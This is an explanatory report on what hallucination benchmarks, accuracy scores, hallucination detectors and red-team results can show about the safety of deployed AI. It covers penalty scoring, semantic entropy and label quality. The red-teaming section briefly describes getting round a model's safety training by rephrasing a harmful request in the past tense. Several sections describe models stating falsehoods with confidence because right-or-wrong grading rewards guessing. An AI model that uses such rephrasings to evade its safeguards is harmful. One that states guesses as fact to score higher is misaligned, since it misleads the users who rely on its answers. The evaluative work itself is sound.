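# What hallucination detection, accuracy scores and red-teaming can and cannot show about the safety of deployed AI

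## What do hallucination, accuracy and red-team results claim to say about safety?

People who build, buy or regulate AI language systems rely heavily on three kinds of test result to decide whether a system is safe enough to release to users. An accuracy score is the share of factual questions that a system answers correctly. Hallucination results measure how often it states things that are false or unsupported, and how reliably software can detect such statements. Red-team results record how often testers managed to make it produce something harmful. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* that people routinely use benchmark results (scores on a fixed set of test questions) to support claims that a model is safe, reliable and ready to deploy. How well the results support such claims depends on what each number measures and on what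 "safe" means.

### The model and the system around it

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's numerical settings whenever a prediction is wrong. Further training then rewards the kinds of answer that people prefer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, points out that the training objective captures only part of what developers want. Predicting the next word well overlaps with giving accurate, helpful answers but is a different aim, which is one reason a fluent answer can be false.

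People almost always use an AI model as part of a larger system. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing, web access and links to other applications. A deployed system also has standing instructions from whoever runs it, and often a filter that blocks certain requests or answers. One company can build a customer-service assistant on another company's model, so the same model may be part of many systems, each with its own users and ways of failing.

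The parts of a product that surround the model change test results. Encarnación and colleagues put 401 multiple-choice questions about social bias and safety, drawn from two benchmarks, to OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant through both the public ChatGPT page and the programming interface (API) that software developers use. They asked each question three times each way with web search on and three times with it off, and collected 4,812 answers. With search off, the chat page was less accurate than the API on both benchmarks, but only by 2 or 3 percentage points. Turning search on lowered accuracy by as much as 8 points and, on one benchmark, made the chat page more accurate than the API. The three repeats disagreed on up to 21% of questions. The model often answered questions in one setting that it refused in another.

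The study covers one company's product, and logged-out users answering exam-style questions are hardly typical, so the gaps may differ in size on other systems. But it shows that API scores don't measure the product people use, and most benchmark testing is done through the API.

The difference between a model and the system it runs in is greater for agents, which are systems that take actions such as sending messages or running code. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark for agents, defines what it tests as S = (M, H, E), where M is the model, H is the "harness" (the control software that connects the model to its tools) and E is the environment in which it acts. Changing the harness changes what the same model can do, and therefore the risks it poses.

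### What each measure records

An accuracy score is the number of test questions a system answers correctly. For example, a test might ask a thousand questions, such as what year a particular bridge opened, and check each reply against a reference book. SimpleQA Verified, which Bengio and colleagues use to chart progress in factual recall, is a test of this type, with short questions and short answers. A system may also abstain, meaning that it declines to answer because it does not know, and tests differ in how they score abstentions.

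A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the source the model was given. One example that Bengio and colleagues list is an assistant that cited a nonexistent reduced-fare policy for bereaved passengers. A traveller reading that answer would have had no reason to doubt it.

An answer can meet one half of the definition without meeting the other. Suppose a shop gives its assistant a document saying that customers may return goods within 30 days, and the assistant tells a customer 60 days. The document does not support that answer, but the answer is true if the shop extended the period to 60 days last week and forgot to update the file. In that case, "30 days" would have been faithful to the document but false. A test that compares answers with the document would pass "30 days" and fail "60 days", while a test that compares answers with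 the facts would do the reverse. The glossary definition in Bengio and colleagues, which refers to inaccurate or misleading information presented as factual, does not separate the two cases, so a reader of any hallucination figure has to find out which comparison produced it.

Readers also need to know what a reported percentage is a share of. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) use the example of an "11% hallucination rate" to criticize how rarely such figures come with this information, or with the users and conditions they apply to. The 11% could be a share of all questions, of only the questions the system answered, or of the separate claims inside long answers. A hallucination detector, by contrast, flags individual outputs as probably false or unsupported. Measures of its quality describe the detector, not the error rate of the system it monitors.

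Red-teaming is the deliberate attempt to make a system behave harmfully in order to find its faults. For example, if a system refuses to give instructions for making a dangerous substance, a tester might ask how people used to make it. Bengio and colleagues report that putting a harmful request into the past tense like this can get round a model's safety training. The usual summary figure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful goals that testers achieved under a stated rule for counting success. A person or another language model has to apply that rule, and to decide whether a factual answer counts as correct when accuracy is tested.

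### Why these measures became standard

People have good reasons to rely on these results, most obviously that they take less time and effort to collect than trials with human participants. Encarnación and colleagues collected all their answers within a week by automated querying. In human trials, researchers must recruit and supervise participants, and also protect them if the subject is dangerous. Schwartz and Waters want many more such trials but accept that they have a reputation for being slow and manual. They say benchmarks are popular because they are scalable and quantitative.

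Benchmarks also make it possible to check a vendor's claims. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that most benchmarks are public, so outsiders can reproduce and verify results, and that their clear metrics show policymakers how current models perform and researchers where the gaps are. Buyers can compare products because every model faces the same tasks. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) criticises current testing but credits benchmarking with large improvements in the technology and notes that design, procurement and oversight rely on its results. In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a United States government body, published draft guidelines for automated benchmark testing of language models.

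Developers value quick tests because they typically alternate between adjusting a model and testing it until the results meet their specification, as Bengio and colleagues describe. A test that took six months would be useless for that. Red-teaming by people is less repeatable than a fixed question set because skilled testers change their approach as they go. But this flexibility also lets a team fit its attacks to the particular system and bring in specialists, so it can find faults that no benchmark author had thought to write a question about.

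Critics sometimes give too little attention to the argument that, other things equal, a system that makes half as many errors causes half as much harm through errors. A hospital choosing between two assistants should want the more accurate one if the staff, work and checks would be the same. The argument is less reliable when those conditions differ.

### Exact numbers and valid conclusions

Measurement researchers use "validity" to mean the degree to which a measurement supports the conclusion someone draws from it. A bathroom scale that is correct to the gram, for example, is not a valid measure of blood pressure. When the conclusion is about an abstract quality such as intelligence or safety, researchers call this construct validity.

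*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) separates a benchmark into four parts to make weak links between them easier to find. These are the phenomenon of interest, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and the claim that the benchmark's developers make from the results. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. When a factual accuracy score is used as evidence of safety, the task is answering short questions with known answers, but the claim might be that a pharmacy can let its customers use the system. A high score on the task does not by itself show that this claim is true.

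Bean and colleagues' review of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences suggests that researchers often don't show that their benchmarks measure what they are meant to. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) presented any evidence of this property, called construct validity. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Of the articles that defined what they were measuring, 47.8% used a definition that is open to dispute. Bean and colleagues say this is common in alignment benchmarks, which often target qualities like "harmlessness". Only 16.0% of all the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so the scores are sometimes less precise than they look. The review covers benchmarks of all kinds and ends in 2024, so these percentages can't be used to judge any particular safety test in use today.

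In one of their examples, the questions come from a mathematics exam that forbids calculators, so the numbers are chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on those questions may be correct and still be a poor guide to its performance with large, awkward numbers.

Repeating the test does not fix this. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can yield the same score every time while systematically covering too little of what it is supposed to measure. It separates several questions that the word "validity" tends to obscure, including whether the test items cover the relevant domain and whether scores support claims about behaviour in deployment. A factual benchmark might cover general knowledge well but provide no evidence about behaviour in deployment.

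HELM Safety, a suite of five benchmarks, reports one normalised mean, which readers commonly take as a measurement of model safety. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of one widely used safety benchmark, argues that a score supports a claim about a model only if there is a warrant, meaning an argument that connects the two. A mean can still rank models on overall safety, which is enough for some purposes. But safety decisions often depend on how a model handles a specific risk. For example, a bank cannot tell from a mean of five scores whether its assistant will invent fees.

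### Safety as expected harm

To judge whether any of these numbers supports "safe to deploy", we need a definition of safety that refers to deployment. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, and a safe system as one that is unlikely to cause harm. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025), which studies advice on health and money, adds an important condition by defining the safety of advice in terms of what happens to the individual user "when acted upon". Its scoring scheme starts from a standard risk matrix, which multiplies likelihood by severity.

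For a harm that begins with a wrong answer, the likelihood splits into steps by the ordinary rule for multiplying conditional probabilities. The system must make an error. Given the error, someone must act on it. Given the action, serious harm must follow. Different kinds of use have different chances at each step, so the total is a sum:

H = Σₖ Nₖ × eₖ × aₖ × hₖ

Here H is the expected number of serious harms and k indexes the kinds of use. For each kind, Nₖ is the number of answers, eₖ the chance that an answer contains an error, aₖ the chance that someone acts on the error, and hₖ the chance that acting on it causes serious harm. The formula counts all serious harms equally; a fuller version would weight each by its severity. It also leaves out harm from correct answers, unless "error" is defined to include any output that would be harmful to act on.

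The ranking of two systems can reverse, as a hypothetical example shows. Both systems give 100,000 answers, and for each, 10% of the errors people act on cause serious harm.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with an error | 2% (2,000) | 5% (5,000) |
| Errors that users act on | 50% (1,000) | 10% (500) |
| Serious harms, at 10% of acted-on errors | 100 | 50 |

System A is far more accurate than B but causes twice the harm, perhaps because B displays its sources and users check them, or because a trained employee reads each of B's answers before it goes out. On these figures, B is safer only if its users act on fewer than 20% of its errors. Users may also rely more on an accurate system, since people who seldom find mistakes could well stop looking for them. Bengio and colleagues note that users tend to trust confident-sounding outputs uncritically.

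Expected harm depends on how errors are distributed across kinds of use, as well as on the overall error rate. Suppose the invented System A still has a 2% error rate and users still act on half of the errors, but 90,000 of its answers concern cookery and 10,000 concern medicines. Acting on an error leads to serious harm 2% of the time for cookery and 20% of the time for medicines. If the error rate is the same for both topics, the expected total is 38 serious harms. If it is 1% for cookery and 11% for medicines, the overall rate is still 2%, but the expected total rises to 119.

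An accuracy score or a hallucination rate estimates e for the mix of questions in the test, which may be quite different from the mix in use. A hallucination detector lowers e if the system withholds the answers the detector flags. If the system only attaches a warning, any benefit comes through a and depends on whether users heed the warning. Schwartz and Waters object that safety evaluations often consider factual errors in the abstract and overlook whether users correct them or pass them on. They propose large trials with ordinary users as one way to find out.

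An attack success rate is the chance of a harmful output when someone is trying to obtain one, under the testers' conditions and with the testers' skill. To estimate expected harm from it, we also need to know how often people try and how much the output adds to what they could have found or done without the system. A 30% success rate could imply very little expected harm for an assistant that twenty colleagues use to search their own files, and a great deal for one open to the public.

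## What does a factual accuracy score measure?

An accuracy score of 60% does not show what the model did with the other 40% of the questions. It may have answered them all wrongly or said each time that it did not know, and anyone who relies on its answers needs to know which.

### Building and grading a factual benchmark

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes how Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built a benchmark of the same name. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. A program drafts each question from an authoritative source, then revises or discards it if it is ambiguous. For example, a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law could have several right answers, so the program narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It dropped a question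 about when the Python 3.13 documentation last changed, because answering it requires remembering one page rather than knowing the language. Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure the final set was hard.

The tested model gets no web search or other tools, and its instructions tell it to answer only if it is confident. Another language model, the judge, compares each reply with the reference answer and grades it as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke, and the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A reply of 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct because it is not precise enough, and 28.0 is incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain, the judge records the question as not attempted. SimpleQA, an older set of short factual questions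 from OpenAI, uses the same grades except partially correct. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal model as one that answers as many questions correctly as possible while making few errors. Both benchmarks calculate accuracy by dividing by the total number of questions, including those the model declined to answer.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a harder benchmark, cites an estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA is faulty. It also notes that GPT-5-thinking reaches 95.1% on SimpleQA with web search, so the test can do little to distinguish between models that can search. SimpleQA's choice of questions matters more for safety than either of these problems. It includes only questions whose answers stay the same over time, which makes grading fair but leaves out things customers and patients ask about, such as this month's fees or the latest guidance on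 a drug.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

A test that gives one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else scores a wrong answer the same as "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this kind of scoring helps explain why models still state falsehoods with confidence. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI.

Kalai and colleagues begin with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The model learns spelling well because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't, so it has little to go on for a stranger's birthday it has seen once or never. They prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that such a model will make errors even if its training text contains none. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays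 wrong.

A model could avoid these errors by declining to answer, and later training could teach it to do so. But if its best guess has a probability p of being right, right-or-wrong grading gives a guess p points on average and an abstention 0, so guessing scores higher on average whenever p is above 0. Even guessing a birthday at random earns about 1/365 of a point on average. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that declines to answer when it is unsure.

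Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, gives partial credit, but under its scoring guide an abstention may still score lower than an answer with factual errors. Several of the ten use language models as judges, which occasionally accept wrong answers, so even a wrong guess can earn credit.

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it is less certain that scoring is a main cause of the hallucinations people see, because the argument rests on incentives and a survey of benchmarks. Developers also have private tests and paying customers, and both may discourage confident errors.

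*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an OpenAI post that accompanied the paper, clearly shows the effect on rankings by comparing two OpenAI models on SimpleQA.

| SimpleQA result | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

The older model, o4-mini, scored two points higher on accuracy than OpenAI's newer model but gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. OpenAI had a reason to pick an example that flattered its newer model, but a leaderboard that showed only accuracy would still have ranked these two models the wrong way round for most purposes.

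### Making wrong answers cost something

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is an old one from school examinations, which is to take points off for wrong answers. They choose the size of the penalty so that it matches a stated level of confidence, t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right then expects to score

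p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The denominator on the right is positive for any t below 1, so the expression is positive exactly when p is greater than t. Answering therefore improves the expected score only when the model's confidence exceeds t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 at t = 0.75 (the paper's figure of 2 appears to be a slip), and 9 at t = 0.9. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading is the case where t = 0 and there is no penalty for a wrong answer.

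Kalai and colleagues want the test instructions to state the threshold. If a benchmark doesn't state it, no single level of caution is best for every threshold the benchmark might use. Stating it also allows a further check: as the threshold rises, a model with reliable confidence estimates should abstain more often and make fewer errors. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later article in *Nature* by Kalai and his co-authors, calls such tests "open rubric" evaluations. It suggests converting existing benchmarks to this form, because tests devoted to hallucination rarely appear on the leaderboards that developers care about.

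Someone still has to choose t. The 2025 paper acknowledges that the ideal penalty would reflect likely real-world harm, which depends on the application and its users. The penalty represents both the chance that someone acts on an error and the damage that follows. A pub quiz could reasonably use a t near zero, while a pharmacy might want 0.9 or more.

The choice of penalty for wrong answers hardly affects the ranking of the two SimpleQA results. Any penalty above about 0.04 points puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. With a penalty of 1 point, it scores −4 points per hundred questions and o4-mini scores −51. Both score lower than a program that replied "I don't know" to every question, which would score zero.

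### Net scores in practice

Jackson and colleagues built a penalty of this kind into AA-Omniscience. Their Omniscience Index is

OI = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

This score runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a right answer adds, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of t = 0.5. Partial answers and abstentions count as zero.

Two hypothetical systems each face 100 questions. The first answers 60 correctly and 40 wrongly, so its index is 20. The second answers 50 correctly and 10 wrongly and abstains on 40, so its index is 40, even though its accuracy is ten points lower. This ranking depends on the penalty for wrong answers, which here is one point each. If each wrong answer loses less than a third of a point, the first system scores higher. If the penalty is 9 points, the totals are −300 and −40, and neither system should answer such questions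 unaided.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the index. A model that abstained from every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025. Every model attempted at least 42% of the questions, but a system can get a respectable score and still be useless to the people asking, some of whom will then look for an answer from a worse source.

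In the 2025 results, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but they gave so many wrong answers that Claude 4.1 Opus, with 36% accuracy, had the highest index score, 4.8. Only three models scored above zero on the index.

Models now do much better. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis launched a new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, in which a different model leads on each of the three measures. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score (54), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy (68%, with a net score of 46), and Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate (4%). Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all answers that were not correct, including abstentions.

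Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% wrongly. Carbon's net score and its 11% hallucination rate together imply that it answered about 59% correctly and about 5% wrongly. Carbon therefore answered fewer questions correctly but made less than a quarter as many errors. On this evidence, Carbon looks like the better choice for an assistant whose users rarely check its answers, though researchers who verify everything might prefer Fable.

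Artificial Analysis also includes the benchmark in its overall ranking of models, where accuracy counts for 10% and avoiding hallucination for another 5%, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. So at least one prominent leaderboard has moved some way towards what Kalai and colleagues asked for.

### Long answers and their sources

Questions with one-line answers are easy to grade, but people often ask for explanations and then follow up. Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to cover this kind of use. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question after each of the tested model's first two replies, so each conversation has three turns. The instructions require the tested model to cite sources for its factual claims.

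For questions outside programming, the judge splits each answer into separate claims and checks each one in two ways. It searches for the cited source to confirm that it exists and the details are right, then reads the full text to see whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In one example, an answer cited the real SimpleQA paper for the statement that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge, but SimpleQA's rules require answers that don't change over time. Checking only that the paper existed would have missed this error. For programming questions, the judge looks for packages and functions that don't exist and marks the whole response as hallucinated if it finds any.

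The results from February 2026, as percentages hallucinated, include two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search:

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search | GPT-5.2-thinking | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research questions | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
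| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved the average rate for Claude Opus 4.5, but the rate rose slightly for Opus 4.5 in programming and for GPT-5.2-thinking in law. Companies have since replaced both models, so the figures reflect early 2026.

Search reduced faulty citations much more than it reduced unsupported claims about the cited sources. On research questions, it cut the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% of the claims still lacked support in the source they cited. For GPT-5.2-thinking, the share of unsupported claims was 51.6%. Fan and colleagues suggest that claims remained unsupported partly because many papers exist mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the links they found.

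The conversations also showed models repeating earlier errors, which single questions cannot reveal. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's opening answer reappeared in later turns, probably because the model builds on its own earlier text. In programming, the rate fell as conversations went on, perhaps because the requests became narrower.

The 60% figure is not the share of Opus 4.5's statements that are false, because a claim can be true even if the cited source does not support it. The test also differs from ordinary use. Half of the research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations, which few users would ask about, and an ordinary chat does not usually demand a source for every fact. When Fan and colleagues compared the judge with two postgraduate students on about 120 claims, it agreed with them on 97.0% of decisions about whether the reference was right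 but only 87.9% of decisions about whether the source supported the claim. A difference of a few points between two models could easily come from the judge's errors.

In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues compared obscure but real artworks and papers with invented ones. The models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and to guess about the real ones. Fan and colleagues think that a model retains enough traces of an obscure item to encourage a guess, but not enough to get it right. If so, a test that measures caution with made-up names will overestimate how careful a model is when a user asks about a rare disease or a minor court case.

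### Why published hallucination rates disagree

Hallucination rates from different sources range from about 1% to more than 90% for models released within a year or so of each other. Most of the spread comes from differences in how testers measured them.

The denominator alone can change the picture. Here are the SimpleQA results again, with the same wrong answers divided by three different totals:

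| Wrong answers as a share of | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 26% | 75% |
| Questions attempted | 54% | 76% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

Any of these figures could appear in a brochure as "the hallucination rate". The bottom row follows Artificial Analysis's definition, and it can mislead anyone who takes it for a share of all answers. A hypothetical model that gets 95 questions right and 5 wrong, with no abstentions, has a rate of 100%. Another that gets 10 right and 45 wrong and abstains on 45 has a rate of 50%, despite making nine times as many errors. The rate measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining when it doesn't know the answer, not how many errors a user should expect.

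The difficulty of the questions matters at least as much. According to Fan and colleagues, models in the GPT-5 family hallucinate in only about 1% of claims on LongFact, a benchmark of long answers about well-documented topics, even without web search. On HalluHard, GPT-5 without search averages 71.8%. The benchmarks also differ in how answers are judged, as LongFact answers are usually checked against short search extracts and HalluHard answers against whole documents. Some test makers select questions that models fail. *HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark that checks answers against a reference model of a world, reports average hallucination rates between 15.5% and 20.0% for seven models on a "hard subset". That subset includes only tasks on which five or more models had hallucination rates of at least 20%.

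Settings that a buyer might never see also change the result. On HalluHard's legal questions, GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 46.4% of claims with reasoning off and 25.7% with reasoning set to high. Opus 4.5's hallucination rate barely changed between low and high reasoning effort.

An error rate that counts whole answers instead of claims tends to rise with answer length. If 2% of a model's claims are wrong and the errors are independent, an answer with 5 claims has about a 10% chance of containing an error, and one with 50 claims has a 64% chance. When the rate counts claims, padding answers with safe statements lowers it. Fan and colleagues count claims in three fields and whole responses in programming, so HalluHard's average combines two different units. The average can still rank models that took the same test, but the 60% is not a percentage of claims or of responses.

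### Comparisons that a score can support

Most of these problems disappear when models are tested with the same questions, instructions, tools and judge. The absolute numbers may still be hard to interpret, but a large difference between two models probably reflects a real difference in how they handle that kind of question. Scores from different versions of the same benchmark may not be comparable. Version 1.1 of the Artificial Analysis benchmark dropped questions that had become too easy, so most models' scores fell even though the models had not got worse.

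Small differences in accuracy are less reliable. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, and each model answers them once. If those questions are a random sample of the ones that matter, an accuracy of 68% has a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. The top three accuracy results on the current list are 68%, 67% and 66%, close enough for a buyer to treat as a tie. The first two come from the same model at different effort settings.

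Models might also have seen the published questions during training. Artificial Analysis keeps some questions private, and across 86 models the scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average, so memorisation does not seem to be inflating its results much.

An overall ranking can also hide how well models perform in the field a buyer cares about. In the 2025 results, the top models in the six domains came from three laboratories, so a law firm would do better to compare scores on the legal questions alone. Those scores still measure the model without documents, search or a lawyer to check its answers. The firm can use them to draw up a shortlist, but not to predict how often a finished product will mislead its staff.

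## How do hallucination detectors work, and how reliable are they?

Unlike the graders of a factual benchmark, an operator whose system answers the public doesn't have the right answers and has to judge each response by other evidence. A hallucination detector turns that evidence into a score and flags the response if the score passes a threshold that the operator chooses.

Most detectors use one of four kinds of evidence. Some run the same question through the model several times and measure how much the answers disagree. Some read signals from inside the model. Some compare the answer with a document supplied by the operator, and others use a second model to search for evidence and judge the answer. The kind of evidence largely determines which errors a detector can catch.

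### Disagreement among repeated answers

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so asking a question twice can produce two different answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give the example of a model asked what the drug sotorasib targets. Given identical instructions, the model sometimes names the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, G12D. The researchers call answers that are both wrong and arbitrary "confabulations", which they treat as one of several kinds of hallucination.

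Counting differently worded replies would raise too many alarms, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, the method that Farquhar and colleagues developed, measures variation in meaning instead. The program first collects ten answers to the question. A second language model then compares the answers and decides whether they imply each other in the context of the question. Answers that do so go into one group. The last step calculates the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how widely probability is spread:

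SE = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of meaning i. The full method estimates pᵢ from the probabilities the model gave to the words of each answer. A simpler version uses the share of answers with that meaning and works about as well. It needs only the text of the answers, so customers can use it on a model whose inner workings they cannot see.

Suppose that ten answers about the year a bridge opened split into six for 1932, three for 1934 and one for 1936. The entropy is

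−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten different years would give about 2.30, the maximum for ten answers, and ten identical answers give 0. The result is also 0 if all ten answers name the same wrong year. A model that has learned a wrong date and repeats it every time therefore passes the test.

The score also applies to the question rather than to the answer the user sees, so in the bridge example it is 0.90 whether the system displays 1932 or 1936.

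Researchers usually grade detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1, and a coin toss scores 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues tested detectors with six models on five sets of questions, ranging from trivia to biology and school arithmetic. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignored meaning and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true. Accuracy also rose when the system refused to answer the questions with the highest entropy.

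Some mistakes come from the grouping step. For a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the program put "1998" and "1 October 1998" into different groups and wrongly treated the answer as doubtful. The program can also group answers that should be separate. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post by the Oxford research group behind the method, describes a case where the program treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about encephalitis, where the difference matters.

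Longer answers need an extra step, because a model might describe someone's family in one answer and their career in the next without contradicting itself. Farquhar and colleagues had a program split each answer into separate claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and then measure the entropy of new replies to those questions. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-documented people, this method did better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

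OATML estimates that semantic entropy takes roughly ten times the computation of a plain answer. The more serious limitation is that it misses consistent errors. As Farquhar said in a University of Oxford announcement (2024), "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." Agreement between answers is evidence of truth only if the model's mistakes are mostly arbitrary, though *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, describes low entropy as "suggesting factual grounding". A misconception common in the training text would produce wrong answers that agree.

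The good results in 2024 suggest that arbitrary errors were a large share of all errors in the models tested, which were Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral. The researchers withheld the passages containing the answers to provoke more mistakes. The share of arbitrary errors could be quite different for a current model that searches the web.

### Signals inside the model

Repeated sampling is slow, so many researchers look for signs of error in the calculations behind a single answer. The simplest signal is perplexity, which is high when the model gave low probabilities to the words it produced. Perplexity can mislead because a model may have many good ways to phrase a correct answer and so give each one a fairly low probability.

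*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) proposes a method that measures how uncertain a model is as it generates an answer, combines the average with the highest value, and compares the result with a reference distribution. In the paper's tests on eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, the method's performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of methods that sample many answers. If independent tests confirm this, operators could get much of the benefit of repeated sampling with a fraction of the computation.

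Other detectors use hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. Researchers collect answers that people or another model have labelled as true or false, record the hidden states for each one, and train a small classifier, or probe, to predict the label from those numbers. SAPLMA is a well-known example. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains its probes to predict semantic entropy instead of truth, so the detector doesn't have to sample several answers each time it is used. Because these probes learn to predict disagreement between sampled answers, they will presumably also miss many of the errors that a model makes consistently.

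A model's developer and anyone who runs an open model can see its hidden states. A company that uses a closed model through an API usually cannot see them, so it cannot use detectors that rely on them, however accurate.

### Comparison with documents and searches for evidence

Many business systems look up documents before they answer, and a detector can check the answer against the same documents. It estimates whether they support each sentence or phrase, often using a small model trained for the purpose. This can expose an error that the system repeats every time, provided the documents are right.

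Text can lack support in the sources without being wrong. *HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 115 conversations between legal experts and a chatbot that advises consumers in India. Two published detectors that compare answers with sources, HHEM 2.1 and LettuceDetect, found nearly every hallucination but also flagged a lot of harmless text, including clarifying questions and polite offers of help.

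| Detector | Flags that were right | Hallucinations found |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM 2.1 | 28% | 98% |
| LettuceDetect | 31% | 97% |
| HalluDetect, using GPT-4o mini | 54% | 94% |

HalluDetect, which Anaokar and colleagues designed, retrieves twice as many documents as the chatbot used and asks a language model to list the unsupported statements. The model then rates each one for severity from 1 to 5, and the program discards anything below 4. This removes most flags on polite phrases, but almost half of the remaining flags are wrong. In one case it flagged an email address as invented because it was not in the legal documents, although the user had typed it earlier in the conversation. The evaluation may also favour HalluDetect somewhat, because the annotators used its output to label the conversations.

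A judge model that searches for evidence splits an answer into claims and checks each one against pages it finds and reads, as the judge in the HalluHard benchmark does. It therefore does not have to rely on the operator's files.

Searching is probably the most promising way to catch an error that a model makes consistently about a matter of public record, because the evidence comes from outside the model. But it takes longer than reading a probability, and it is little help in checking a statement about a customer's own account. The judge also needs a rule for claims it finds no evidence about, since a claim can be true even if no web page mentions it.

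### How poor labels inflated detection scores

To calculate an AUROC, researchers must first label each answer as right or wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a poor labelling method can inflate a detector's measured performance. Many earlier studies labelled answers with ROUGE, which measures the word overlap between an answer and a reference answer. A common rule counts any answer that scores below 0.3 as a hallucination.

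That rule penalises long answers even when they are correct. If the reference answer is the single word "Portugal" and the model gives a correct ten-word sentence containing it, the overlap score is about 0.18, so the rule would label the answer a hallucination. A detector that reacts to length would then get credit for flagging it.

Janiak and colleagues compared word overlap with labels from GPT-4o mini, which judged whether each answer was factually correct. They used about 11,600 questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD and NQ-Open, which consists of real Google queries. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, generated the answers.

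To find out which labels to trust, three people independently checked 200 of Mistral's answers. They judged that about 74% of the answers GPT-4o mini had labelled as hallucinated were wrong, compared with 40% of those labelled as hallucinated by word overlap. Janiak and colleagues made sure the sample included plenty of answers on which the two methods disagreed, so the gap would probably be smaller in a random sample. GPT-4o mini's labels were better but still far from perfect, since about a quarter of the answers it had labelled as hallucinated were not judged wrong.

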